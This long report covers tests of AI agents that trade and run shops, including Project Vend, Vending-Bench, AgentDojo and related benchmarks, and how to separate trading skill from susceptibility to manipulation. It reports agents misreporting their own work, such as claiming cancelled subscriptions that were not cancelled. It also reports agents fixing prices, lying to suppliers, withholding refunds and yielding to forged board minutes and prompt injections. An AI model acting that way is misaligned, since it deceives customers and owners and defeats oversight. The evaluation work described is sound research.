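A sale that passes the audit can still be unsafe, because the audit checks only whether the item was available and in the stated condition. Under ordinary instructions, a tested agent committed one of the six failures in 38% of the deals that passed the audit. For example, an agent might deliver the phone it promised but reveal its owner's address during the sale.

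### Asking agents whether they would cheat

BazaarBench mostly judges agents by their actions, while *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) also asked its agents what they would do. In its simulated market, ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on the much older GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds. A high-quality product cost $4 to make and sold for $8, while a low-quality one cost $2 and sold for $3. Buyers learned the true quality only after paying. A seller could therefore make $4 by honestly selling a high-quality product, or $6 by passing off a low-quality one as high-quality.

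Buyers rated each purchase, and the ratings became public after a delay. In every round, the researchers interviewed each seller about five known weaknesses of such reputation systems. Each question described a situation and offered two choices, one exploitative and one compliant. The sellers did not remember the interviews, so the questions could not influence their later trading. They chose the exploitative answer at these rates:

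| Weakness | Exploitative choice in the interview | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Last round | Sell low quality because reputation no longer matters | 100% |
| New identity | Start again under a new identity to erase bad reviews | 63.4% |
| No history yet | Sell low quality before buyers know the seller | 43.4% |
| Building up ratings | Cut prices to gain a good reputation quickly | 23.2% |
| Delayed ratings | Cheat before bad reviews appear | 16.2% |

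Lei and colleagues conclude that agents exploit these weaknesses without being told to. But the prompt gave sellers the sole objective of maximising profit and allowed them to advertise any quality, regardless of what they produced. It also included a calculation of the profit from a false claim. BazaarBench's ordinary prompt, by contrast, forbids lying. The interviews therefore show what GPT-4o says it would do when the rules permit deception, but provide little evidence of how an agent would behave if its owner had asked it to be honest.

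Some answers are hard to interpret because of how the questions were worded. In the question about a new identity, every seller read that it had many bad reviews because of past fraud, whether or not this was true. The question about building up ratings referred to lower prices, although the market fixed all prices. A seller that chose to cut prices may also have meant an ordinary introductory offer.

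The sellers often acted quite differently from how they said they would in interviews. They chose a new identity in 63.4% of the interviews but took one only 10.6 times per run, out of 100 seller turns. Some of that gap is expected, since a seller with good reviews has no reason to erase them. The contrast is clearer in the last round. Every seller said it would switch to low quality then, but the number of low-quality products on sale stayed at roughly 10 to 13 a round from the second round through the last.

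False listings are better evidence that the agents deceived buyers. Of the units sellers listed, 26.2% were low-quality products advertised as high-quality. The rate was 12.8% in the reputation-only market used for a later comparison, so it was not very stable. Both figures are well below the 100% that would have maximised profit. Buyers had enough money to buy everything on offer, and they did, so no seller lost a sale because of a bad rating. The experiment therefore can't show how well ratings would deter cheating in a market where buyers avoid badly rated sellers.

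Stated intentions can still help testers decide what to test. An agent that says it would cheat in the last round is worth testing in a last round where it could gain by cheating. But an interview can't replace that test, because the answer has no consequences for the agent and depends on how the question is worded. An interview would also miss an agent like GPT-5.4-mini in BazaarBench, which listed items it didn't own without considering whether it owned them.

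Lei and colleagues also tested a change to the market's rules. A seller could back its claim of high quality with an $8 deposit, called a warrant. A buyer who received a low-quality product could challenge the claim for $1 and win the deposit. A seller who lost the deposit would lose $2 on the sale instead of making $6. If buyers challenged a quarter of the false claims, cheating would earn an average of $4, the same as an honest sale. If they challenged more, honest sales would earn more than cheating.

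Warrants reduced the share of falsely advertised products from 12.8% of sales to 3%. Sellers' total profits rose by about a third, and buyers' gains nearly doubled. But warrants made little difference when the researchers told sellers that competitors were cutting prices. In those runs, they sold an average of 8 falsely advertised products per run with warrants and 9.8 without, a small gap given how much the runs varied.

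## Project Vend and Vending-Bench: agents running a shop

The sellers in BazaarBench started with goods to sell and traded for a week. An agent that runs a shop must also decide what to stock, find suppliers and set prices, and keep doing this for months without running out of money. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI agents, have tested this in real shops. Andon Labs has also built a simulated vending machine business, which makes it possible to compare many models.

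### The first shop

Anthropic's June 2025 report *Project Vend* describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, had instructions to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, email wholesalers, keep notes, talk to customers on Slack and change the checkout prices. It could also pay Andon Labs by the hour to restock the shelves.

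The emails went only to Andon Labs, whose staff played the wholesaler without telling the agent. But the customers were real, and many immediately tried to get the agent to misbehave.

The shop lost money, partly through poor business judgement. Its net worth fell most steeply when it bought a large number of metal cubes, which had become a craze in the office. Claudius quoted prices for the cubes without checking what they cost, and offered them at a loss. It also missed easy profits. One customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink. The six cans cost $15 online, but Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind, passing up $85. It raised a price because of high demand just once, when it increased the price of a citrus fruit from $2.50 to $2.95.

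Claudius also invented facts. For a time it told customers to send payments to a Venmo account it had made up. On March 31 it described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist, and the next day it promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic doesn't know why this happened. For a shop, the false payment details were a more serious error than the blazer promise, because a customer who followed them could have lost money.

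The third problem was that Claudius gave way to customers. They talked it into issuing discount codes, lowering prices it had already quoted, and giving away items ranging from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. It offered Anthropic employees 25% off, although they made up about 99% of its customers. A 25% discount on a snack that cost the shop $2 and sold for $2.60 would turn a 60-cent profit into a 5-cent loss. When an employee pointed out the problem, Claudius agreed and announced that it would end the codes, but it was offering them again within days.

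Only some of this was manipulation. An agent that grants a discount to anyone who asks has low competence, since a customer who simply asks hasn't misled it, but an agent that grants one because the customer invented a company policy has been susceptible to manipulation. Claudius could refuse customers, and did when they asked for sensitive items or for instructions on making harmful substances. Anthropic suspects that Claudius's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to please customers.

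### A better model and a manager

Anthropic then changed the shop's model, tools and instructions for the second phase, according to its December report, *Project Vend* (2025). Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It could see what it had paid for each item, keep customer records, compare suppliers in a web browser and collect payment before ordering. It had instructions to check costs and delivery times before answering a request. It still had to ask a person to make its purchases.

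Two other agents also joined Claudius. Clothius designed and sold custom merchandise, and Seymour Cash acted as chief executive and set sales targets. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

Anthropic thinks the compulsory checks were among the most useful changes. They raised prices and lengthened waits, but made both more realistic. Anthropic's view is plausible, but the experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the model, tools and instructions changed together, and the customers, who were staff, had begun to tire of pressing for discounts.

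The chief executive, Seymour Cash, probably helped less than the drop in discounts and giveaways suggests. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. One extra full refund on a $10 item cancels out the saving from five fewer 20% discounts, because the refund costs the shop $10 and each discount costs $2. Seymour Cash also approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused. Anthropic says the shop may have made money despite its chief executive, which ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses.

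Staff could still talk the agents into bad decisions. One engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. The two agents were ready to agree on 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound, with the shop paying the difference if the price rose. A January price of 80 cents would have cost the shop $60. The contract was also illegal, because a 1958 American law bans trading in onion futures. The agents dropped it only after another employee told them it was illegal.

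In another case, a staff member reported shoplifting, and Claudius tried to hire that person as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. It also believed an unsupported claim that a whole department had voted on a name for the chief executive, and announced that an employee called Mihir had been elected to run the business. The shoplifting report may have been true, so the illegal wage offer was a failure of competence, while the election announcement resulted from manipulation, because the vote was invented.

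### Three weeks in a newsroom

The Wall Street Journal tried both versions of the shop in late 2025. To Vima republished the account by Joanna Stern, the journalist who stocked the machine. The first version, on Claude Sonnet 3.7, kept to its rules while only a few colleagues could message it, but it became easier to persuade after nearly 70 journalists joined the channel. One reporter spent more than 140 messages persuading it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced that everything would be free for a day. A colleague then told it to stop charging, citing an invented company rule, and it set every price to zero. It also bought a PlayStation 5 and a live fish and gave them away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red.

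After a week, the journalists got the second version, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash. This version refused price cuts and special orders for a while. The same reporter then forged a company document and board minutes in which the board suspended Seymour Cash's authority and all for-profit sales. Claudius told Seymour Cash, which eventually accepted the suspension, and everything was free again.

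The second version seems to have been harder to fool, since it turned down ordinary requests and gave in to a much more elaborate trick. But the comparison is imperfect, because the journalists had already practised on the first version for a week. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested the long history of messages may have made the agent lose track of its instructions. Anthropic also said this model had fewer guardrails than the Claude it offers to the public. Whatever the cause, a minimum price the agents could not change would have prevented the giveaways in both versions.

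### A year with one vending machine

Andon Labs built its simulation, *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), before the first real shop opened. Agents had to stock a vending machine, place orders, set prices and pay a daily fee. Each task is easy, but a run took more than 20 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes). The aim was to test whether an agent that can do each task once can keep doing them all sensibly. Performance varied widely.

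The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, gives the agent $500 to run a vending machine for one simulated year. The agent searches for suppliers, orders by email, and moves the goods from storage to the machine. Sales depend on the price, weather, season and day of the week. The machine costs $2 a day, and a run ends early if the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. An agent that did nothing would run out of money after 250 days and fail before the end of the year.

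More can also go wrong in the second version. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices, or attract a buyer with one offer and then substitute a worse one. Honest suppliers bargain for as much as they can get. Deliveries arrive late, reliable suppliers go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds.

The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, and the agent is told that nothing else counts. Unsold stock is worth nothing at that point, so a sensible agent runs it down in the last few weeks. The goodwill of suppliers and customers is also worth nothing then, so the agent has the same reason to cheat in the final days as sellers in the last round of a reputation market.

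### The scores in September 2026

The leaderboard in late September had GPT-6 Astra in first place. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), published on September 24, added three newer models. Together they give this top seven:

| Model | Average final balance | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | ± $1,074 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | ± $2,094 |
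| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | ± $1,181 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | ± $1,338 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | |

Each average comes from only five or six runs, so small differences mean little. Opus 5 is $245 ahead of Opus 4.7, far less than either model's margin, so their order could easily reverse if both ran again. Astra's $4,333 lead over Opus 5 is more convincing. It is solid if the margins describe the spread between single runs, but less certain if they describe the uncertainty in the averages.

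An average can also hide a disastrous run. Suppose one model finishes four one-year runs with $10,000 and a fifth with $1,000, while another finishes all five with $8,000. The first has a higher average ($8,200), but many shop owners would prefer the second, because an owner gets one year at a time rather than the average of five. Andon Labs lets readers switch the leaderboard to the geometric mean, which penalises bad runs more heavily. The first model's geometric mean is about $6,300, while the second's is still $8,000.

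Even the best models earn far less than they could. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a short description by a research organisation that tracks AI progress, cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year. Astra's balance is about a quarter of that. The estimate doesn't show how much an ordinary shopkeeper would make in the same simulation.

According to Andon Labs, the leading models all keep using their tools at a steady rate throughout the year and get good prices, either by bargaining persistently with suppliers or by finding better ones.

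### Price agreements between agents

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location, and each is scored on its own balance. They can also trade and cooperate. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games in September and averaged $10,530, compared with $8,094 for Opus 5.5 and $7,930 for Grok 4.7. All three earned less than they had alone, as might be expected when machines compete for the same customers.

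Competing agents can avoid a price war by agreeing not to undercut each other. Inc. Russia describes a series of games from July 2026 in which GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks that cost $1.50 a bottle for less than $2.15. Once the others had agreed, Sol cut its price to $2.14. Claude Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and it matched the new price the next day. Sol then asked the game's management to punish Opus 5 for breaking the agreement, which Sol had broken first. The management accepted complaints but never intervened.

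Suppose three machines make such an agreement, and each sells 20 bottles a day at $2.15 for a profit of $13. If one cuts its price by a cent and takes all 60 sales, it earns $38.40 and the others earn nothing. If all three then compete until the price reaches $1.60, each earns only $2. Compared with that price war, the agreement earns each machine $11 more a day and costs buyers a total of $33 more a day. The agents' scores count the extra profit but not the cost to buyers.

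Several of Anthropic's models have made price agreements in these tests. The website Claude World reports that Claude Opus 4.6 recruited all three of its competitors into one, and Futurism reports that the price of bottled water rose to $3. Opus 4.6 also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and sold chocolate bars to desperate rivals at a large markup. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three models to propose fixing prices in the Arena, and that it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its Arena games in July.

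The three models in the September games did not collude. This is encouraging, but four games are too few to rule out collusion. A group of agents that fixed prices in a quarter of its games would have about a 32% chance of not fixing prices in any of four games. Collusion also depends on the other agents taking part, so the same model might behave differently against other opponents.

Andon Labs also counted broken agreements in the July games. Opus 5 broke 11, Sol two and Kimi K3 one. This count measures honesty towards competitors, but it shouldn't simply be added to the number of cartels, because forming a cartel harms customers while breaking the agreement can help them. When Sol broke its promise and charged a cent less, it cheated its rivals but gave buyers a slightly lower price.

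### Untrue statements to suppliers and customers

Agents have also lied to suppliers to get better prices. Opus 4.6 told one supplier that it was a loyal customer and bought more than 500 units a month exclusively from them, though it had already ordered from others. According to Claude World, this won a 40% price cut. Fable 5 and Opus 5 invented lower quotes from competing suppliers.

The September models deceived suppliers too. Andon Labs reports that Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misrepresented terms it had already agreed to. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of not telling suppliers when they sent the same shipment twice.

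The agents treated customers badly mainly over refunds. Inc. quotes Andon Labs' finding that Opus 4.6 lied to customers about refunds. In Inc.'s example, the agent offered a customer $3.50, then decided against paying it. In its review of the year, Opus 4.6 listed avoiding refunds among its successful strategies and claimed to have saved hundreds of dollars. Opus 5 never lied to customers directly, but it deliberately ignored complaints from those who were owed money.

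These results can differ greatly from a developer's own tests. TechFeed points out that days before Andon Labs published its findings, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Both could be correct, because an agent that is honest in a standard audit may still lie when its instructions reward only profit and lying to a supplier would save money.

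### Why a profit score can reward bad conduct

Dishonesty can raise an agent's score, which counts the agent's gains but not the losses to others. If the agent never pays a refund, the money stays in its bank balance. Opus 4.6 claimed to have saved hundreds of dollars this way, which could be more than the $245 gap between Opus 5 and Opus 4.7, so dishonesty alone could decide which of two similar models ranks higher. Similarly, if an agent lies to cut a product's cost by 40%, from $1 to 60 cents, its profit on a $2 sale rises from $1 to $1.40.

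Unlike BazaarBench's ordinary prompt, the Vending-Bench 2 prompt tells the agent that only its final balance counts, so an agent that withholds a refund is pursuing the goal it was given. Withholding refunds is still a good reason not to put the agent in charge of a shop, because real owners rarely list every dishonest act they would object to.

Agents can earn high profits without bad conduct. In April 2026 GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 in the Arena with clean tactics, while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds, according to Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026). That report relies on a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, citing Andon Labs. When each model ran a machine alone, Opus 4.7 came out ahead, with $10,937 to GPT-5.5's $7,524. Neither comparison shows how dishonesty affects profits, because the models differ in many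 other ways.

Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier Claude models but earned less. Honesty may have reduced its earnings, but Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* gives another possible reason. At its highest effort setting, the model used about five times as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7, so it had to compress its record of past events more than twice as often. It may have earned less because it forgot more. To measure how much honesty reduces earnings, a tester would have to run the same model at the same setting, with and without an instruction to deal honestly.

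A simulation can also make dishonesty look more profitable than it would be in a real business. Real customers can dispute card payments, suppliers can stop delivering to a buyer that doesn't pay, and companies that fix prices risk prosecution.

A single balance also reflects both the agent's trading skill and its resistance to fraud, just as the average loss did for the two agents buying printer cartridges. E-Commerce Bench includes a separate component for avoiding fraud, which helps tell the two apart. Testers need to read the results for that component alongside sales, because an agent that never orders anything can't be defrauded.

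### What a live shop and a simulation each reveal

A simulation lets testers give every model the same $500, the same rules and several attempts. But when Anthropic's live shop became profitable, nobody could rerun the same months with the old model and the new tools, or with the new model and no chief executive, to see which changes had helped.

Live shops are better than simulations at producing situations that no tester would have planned, such as the onion contract or the forged board minutes. Anthropic says this is partly why it ran one. Testers can then add these situations to simulations. By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). It drew on its experience with real machines when it added dishonest suppliers and refund demands to Vending-Bench 2. In a later talk, *Vending-Bench*,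 Petersson (2026) describes turning the operating records of real shops, cafes and radio stations into repeatable tests.

Agents may also behave differently when nothing is at stake. The models in the July Arena games knew they were in a simulation, and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) cautions that the results don't prove Opus 5 would act the same way in a live business. Lukas Petersson, one of Andon Labs' founders, replies that people can usually tell a game from real life, but nobody has shown that current models can. That is a fair reason to take the lies seriously, but not to assume they would be as common in a real shop.

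Live tests have a similar problem because their customers, Anthropic's staff and the Journal's reporters, knew the shops were experiments and enjoyed breaking them. Few ordinary customers would write 140 messages to get a free snack, so these shops probably lost more to persuasion than a normal one would. However, a normal shop might attract thieves, who would not return a PlayStation as the Journal did.

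In Vending-Bench 2, the software generates the customers, and the agent only has to offer the right goods at the right price. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents think up their own online businesses and try to sell to real people. Eight of the businesses it lists, including one that prints funeral programmes at short notice, have made a total of 11 sales and lost $1,142. The sample is small, but it suggests that finding customers may be much harder for an agent than serving the ones a simulation supplies.

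Profit is also hard to interpret in a real shop, because people often make some of the most important decisions. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes Andon Market, a San Francisco shop where Luna, a Claude-based agent, manages the business and two human employees. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000, which the rent alone would use up in about 13 months. If the shop fails, its accounts won't show whether a good human manager could have made a profit at that rent.

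## How to test competence and susceptibility to manipulation separately

A tester can distinguish bad trading from susceptibility to manipulation by running the same task in an honest market and in a copy that differs only in its manipulative content.

The idea of testing the two separately comes from computer security. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gave agents 97 everyday tasks, such as paying a bill or reserving a hotel, and combined them with attackers' goals to make 629 test cases. It reported three measures. Benign utility is the share of tasks an agent completes when nobody attacks it. Utility under attack is the share of cases in which it completes the user's task, without harmful side effects, even though an attacker has planted instructions in what it reads. The attack success rate is the share of cases in which it does what the attacker wanted.

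### Two losses from one pair of markets

AgentDojo's tasks end in success or failure, but a purchase has a value in money, so a market tester can also measure how much an agent lost. Call the best available result U\*, the agent's result in the honest market U0, and its result in the manipulated copy U1. Then:

baseline loss = U\* − U0

manipulation loss = U0 − U1

Suppose the best purchase would leave the buyer $10 better off, and two agents each make many such purchases. These are their average results:

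| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Best available result (U\*) | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| Honest market (U0) | $9.00 | $5.00 |
| Manipulated market (U1) | $5.00 | $4.50 |
| Baseline loss | $1.00 | $5.00 |
| Manipulation loss | $4.00 | $0.50 |

A trades well unless someone manipulates it, while B trades badly either way. A tester who ran only the manipulated market would miss this difference, because they would see $5.00 and $4.50 and conclude that the agents were about equally good.

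*CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) used the same subtraction in nine simulated marketplaces, from food delivery to holiday lodging. Each task had one best product. Agents from five model families bought it 78.6% of the time in a neutral marketplace and 17.3% of the time in a version that promoted other products through sponsored placement, rankings, badges and similar methods. The baseline loss was therefore 21.4 percentage points, and the loss from steering was 61.3 points. All the information in the steered marketplace was true, so the test didn't measure how well the agents would detect lies.

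### Why a small manipulation loss can mislead

Agent B's manipulation loss of 50 cents may only mean that B had little to lose. Suppose B completes only ten of 20 attempted purchases, getting the best item each time. Manipulation can't spoil the purchases B doesn't make. If manipulation makes one of the ten completed purchases worthless, B's average falls from $5.00 to $4.50. Agent A gets the best item 18 times, so it has more to lose, and manipulation spoils eight of its purchases.

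B could also have the same averages if it completed all 20 purchases but chose carelessly. It would often pick the bad seller even in the honest market, so manipulation would change little. Testers should report the completion rate for both markets, next to the two losses, because it distinguishes an agent that gets stuck (50%) from one that chooses badly (100%). A low completion rate would reveal a problem like that of the model that seldom paid anyone in Magentic Marketplace.

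Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack. They suggest that weak models often failed at the attacker's task even when they tried to do it. In a later example from *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025), Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B model carried out the attacker's task in only 4.24% of cases on the easiest AgentDojo tasks, but it completed the user's task in only 24.85%.

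*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes how AgentDojo checks whether an agent can carry out an attacker's task by giving it the task openly, as an ordinary request. A market tester could similarly ask the agent to buy from the manipulating seller. If the agent can't make the purchase when asked, its failure to buy under manipulation is not evidence of resistance.

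An agent can also avoid mistakes by referring every decision to its owner. *SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026), which tests agents that book and buy for a user, therefore counts unnecessary questions separately from success. A simple program that always asked before acting succeeded on every task but asked 2.12 unnecessary questions per task. Using it would be safe but would save its owner little effort.

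### Building the two markets

A tester can calculate the losses only if they know the best result. Li and colleagues stored every product's price and features in a structured record, and used software to confirm that exactly one product met all the requirements and was best on every stated preference. A researcher then completed each task by hand in the neutral marketplace. The catalogues also included near misses, such as a cheaper product that failed one requirement, so an agent couldn't succeed just by sorting on price.

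Some tasks should have no acceptable offer, like the low-budget tasks in A2A-NT. In 12% of Liu's test situations, nothing suitable was within budget, so the right action was to book nothing.

The tester then copies the honest market and adds the manipulative content to the copy. Both markets should start with the same goods, buyers and instructions, as in Project Deal's parallel markets. Liu used software to confirm that each variation differed from the original in exactly one part of what the agent saw.

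The change must also not make the choice easier or harder. In one of Liu's variations, the user added a requirement partway through the task, and the success rate rose by 10 points because the new requirement had ruled out all but one option. A manipulated market could have the same flaw if its designer replaced a tempting bad offer with the manipulator's offer. The agent might then make fewer ordinary mistakes, which would hide some of the harm caused by the manipulation.

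### Controls and the errors they prevent

The tester should randomize the order in which offers arrive and use the same orders in both markets. If the manipulating seller always replied first, an agent with first-proposal bias would buy from that seller no matter what its listing claimed, and the bias would look like susceptibility to manipulation.

The honest listing should be as long as the manipulative one. In the examples that Bansal and colleagues published, the listing with false awards is the honest description with the awards added, so an agent might prefer it because it is longer or more noticeable. Adding truthful text of the same length to the honest listing in the same place, such as opening hours and delivery areas, would rule this out. Liu used a similar control to test the effect of a requirement that the user added partway through a task. In a separate version, the user sent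 a message of the same form that only repeated an existing requirement. That message raised success by only 2 points, so the interruption itself explained little of the 10-point rise.

The manipulating seller's offer should be worse than the best one by a known amount, such as $4. If the two were equally good, an agent could believe every false claim without losing anything. The same offer must also appear in the honest market, because some agents will choose it even without manipulation. In Liu's test, agents booked an overpriced option 12% of the time without planted reviews and 33% of the time when a review contained an instruction to book it, so only the 21-point difference is evidence of manipulation.

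A seller that runs on a language model might bargain harder in one run than in another, or exploit a budget that the buyer reveals. The tester could then mistake a change in the seller's bargaining for an effect of the false claim. Scripted sellers prevent this error because they always give the same answer to the same question. But they can't improvise as real sellers do, so it makes sense to measure the losses with scripted sellers first and then repeat the test with language-model sellers.

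Payment software should enforce the same spending limit in both markets. Without a limit, one $5,000 order for a $50 printer could outweigh hundreds of ordinary purchases in the average. Instructions alone are not enough. *Harness Matters* (2026) describes a web agent called Skyvern 1.0 that was filling in a job application that asked for a credit card number. The agent had set itself a rule against giving sensitive information, and at first it left the field blank. But it didn't notice that the form had gone through, so it kept filling it in again and eventually entered the number. Testers should also record every payment the software blocks, because an agent that tries to overspend is unsafe wherever there is no limit.

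### Testing with true and false credentials

An agent that ignores all claims will never believe a false one, but it will also miss useful information. Suppose an electrical job is worth $150 to a customer if a licensed electrician does it and $100 otherwise. One electrician shows a licence number and charges $90. Another has no licence and charges $80. The licence is genuine in half the tasks and false in the rest, and the agent can check it in a public register.

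If the licence is genuine, hiring the electrician who shows it gains the customer $60, compared with $20 for the cheaper one. If it is false, the same choice gains her only $10. Three agents might get these results:

| Agent | Hires the electrician with a genuine licence | Hires the electrician with a false licence | Correct choices | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts every licence | 100% | 100% | 50% | $35.00 |
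| Ignores every licence | 0% | 0% | 50% | $20.00 |
| Checks the register, with a few errors | 95% | 5% | 95% | $38.75 |

A test with only false licences would give a perfect score to the agent that ignores every licence. That agent has no manipulation loss, but it has a baseline loss of $40 whenever the licence is genuine. The agent that trusts every licence has no loss when the licence is genuine and a manipulation loss of $10 when it is false.

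Testers should report both choice rates because the average gain depends on how common false licences are. If only one in ten licences were false, the trusting agent would average $55.00, compared with $54.15 for the checking agent, which sometimes rejects a genuine licence.

*Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) used a similar balance outside markets. Half of its test examples pushed a model from a correct answer toward a wrong one, and the other half did the reverse. Bansal and colleagues tested false awards but no true ones, so their result can't show whether the agents would use a genuine, relevant credential.

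The same principle applies to instructions. If a seller notes that buyers must choose a voltage before ordering, the agent should follow that instruction even though it comes from a third party. *StepGuard* (2026) describes AgentDyn, a test that has shopping tasks and includes helpful third-party instructions of this general kind.

A filter that blocks too much can do more harm than the attacks. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested a filter called PIGuard on an agent that ran on DeepSeek V4 Pro. The filter cut the success rate of a fixed set of attacks from under 10% to zero, but it also cut the share of tasks the agent completed when not under attack from 89.5% to 54.4%. It removed a small manipulation loss but added 35.1 points to the baseline loss.

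### Checking the test with simple programs

Before testing a language model, a tester can run simple programs with known faults to see whether the test detects the right ones:

| Program | Baseline loss | Manipulation loss | Orders completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always buys the best offer | None | None | All |
| Ignores delivery charges | Some | None | All |
| Buys the best offer unless a listing tells it not to | None | Large | All |
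| Never buys | The whole of U\* | None | None |

If the program that ignores delivery charges had a manipulation loss, the two markets would have to differ in some unintended way. For example, the manipulated listing might hide its delivery charge.

Liu ran six such programs. A careful one succeeded in every task without asking an unnecessary question, which showed that all the tasks were possible. One that never asked its user anything succeeded 51% of the time, and one that shared unneeded personal details succeeded 91% of the time. Each program with a single fault failed only where that fault mattered. This is good evidence that the test measures what it is meant to, although it doesn't show that the tasks resemble real shopping.

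### Repeated runs and margins of error

As in Project Deal, a single run in each market isn't enough. Suppose an agent makes the best purchase in 80 of 100 honest tasks and in 70 of the same 100 tasks when they are manipulated. If ten purchases changed from right to wrong and none from wrong to right, the 95% confidence interval for the 10-point loss is roughly 4 to 16 points. If 25 changed from right to wrong and 15 from wrong to right, the interval is roughly −2 to 22 points, and the loss could be due entirely to chance. Testers should compare results task by task and publish the changes in both directions.

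Running a few tasks many times can't replace running many tasks. Li and colleagues ran one model ten times on each of five shopping tasks, and in the steered marketplace it failed all 50 times. This is strong evidence about those five tasks but weaker evidence about large shops in general. Li and colleagues therefore treat all runs of one task as a group when calculating confidence intervals, and Liu does the same with all versions of one situation. Liu also reran two models with different random settings, and their overall success rates hardly changed.

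Small effects should be interpreted cautiously. Li and colleagues conclude that each of their eight steering methods reduced good purchases when used alone. But with scarcity and popularity messages, only one purchase in 60 failed, compared with none in the neutral marketplace, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

A result of zero failures also needs a margin of error. After further training, the Llama model in *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* never carried out the attacker's task. The published percentages imply about 330 test cases, so the true failure rate could be as high as 0.9%. At that rate, a seller whose listing reached a million such agents might mislead 9,000 of them.

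Both losses depend on U0, so they share another source of error. If bad luck lowered agent A's honest result from $9.00 to $8.50, its baseline loss would rise to $1.50 and its manipulation loss would fall to $3.50. Across many agents, such errors would make bad traders look harder to manipulate. A tester who wants to compare the two losses across agents should run the honest market twice and use a separate result for each loss.

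An average can also hide effects that cancel out. In one of Liu's variations, the booking page preselected an optional extra, and the overall success rate didn't change. But when users didn't want the extra, the share of bookings that included it rose from zero to 11.3%. When users did want it, the share in which the agent left it out fell from 40% to 22%.

### Manipulators who learn

Debenedetti and colleagues tried four attacks on every task and counted a success if any of them worked, to approximate a manipulator who keeps changing the wording until something works. This raised the success rate by 10% over their best single attack. In AutoDojo, the filter stopped every fixed attack, but attacks generated for the test still succeeded 8.2% of the time.

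Allowing several attempts also makes it more likely that the agent will fail at least once by chance. Suppose an agent picks the bad seller 10% of the time whatever the listing says. Over five attempts, it will do so at least once 41% of the time. The tester should therefore give the honest market five truthful texts and count failures in the same way. The tester can also let the manipulator practise on one set of tasks and measure the loss on another. The report should state how many attempts the manipulator had, because an agent that resists ten attempts may not resist a thousand.

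Results also depend on how much the user leaves the agent to decide. In AutoDojo's banking tasks, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 66.7% of the time when the request left the agent to work out what to do, and 13.9% of the time when the request specified everything. Real shoppers often make vague requests, so a test that uses only precise ones may underestimate the manipulation loss.

### Records, judges and harmful conduct

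Software should calculate the losses from order and payment records wherever possible. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as a judge because text that manipulates the agent might manipulate the judge too. An agent's own report isn't reliable either. In Liu's test, agents failed to cancel a subscription 440 times when the website made cancelling difficult. In 184 of those cases, they told the user they had cancelled it.

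Some questions still need a judge, such as whether a seller's message was misleading. The judge should not know which model wrote the message or which market it came from, and people should check a sample of its decisions. When the judge's decision contradicts a record on a fact, such as whether a payment went through, the tester should use the record.

Testers should measure the harm an agent does to others separately, because lying can improve these scores, just as it can raise profits in Vending-Bench. Suppose agent A would get $9.00 by bargaining honestly, but invents a rival offer and wins a discount that raises its result to $9.50. Its baseline loss falls from $1.00 to $0.50. The tester should report that smaller loss alongside the number of false statements, because combining them into one penalized score would hide both. Testers can also use staged failure records like those in BazaarBench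 to check whether a lie affected a sale.

Some harm to the agent's own principal doesn't appear in the price either. When a planted review asked for personal details, at least one detail reached the service provider in 41% of Liu's cases, compared with 0.7% of the matching honest cases. The agent might still have booked the right hotel at the right price. Testers therefore also need to count privacy breaches separately in both markets.

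### Agents that recognise a test

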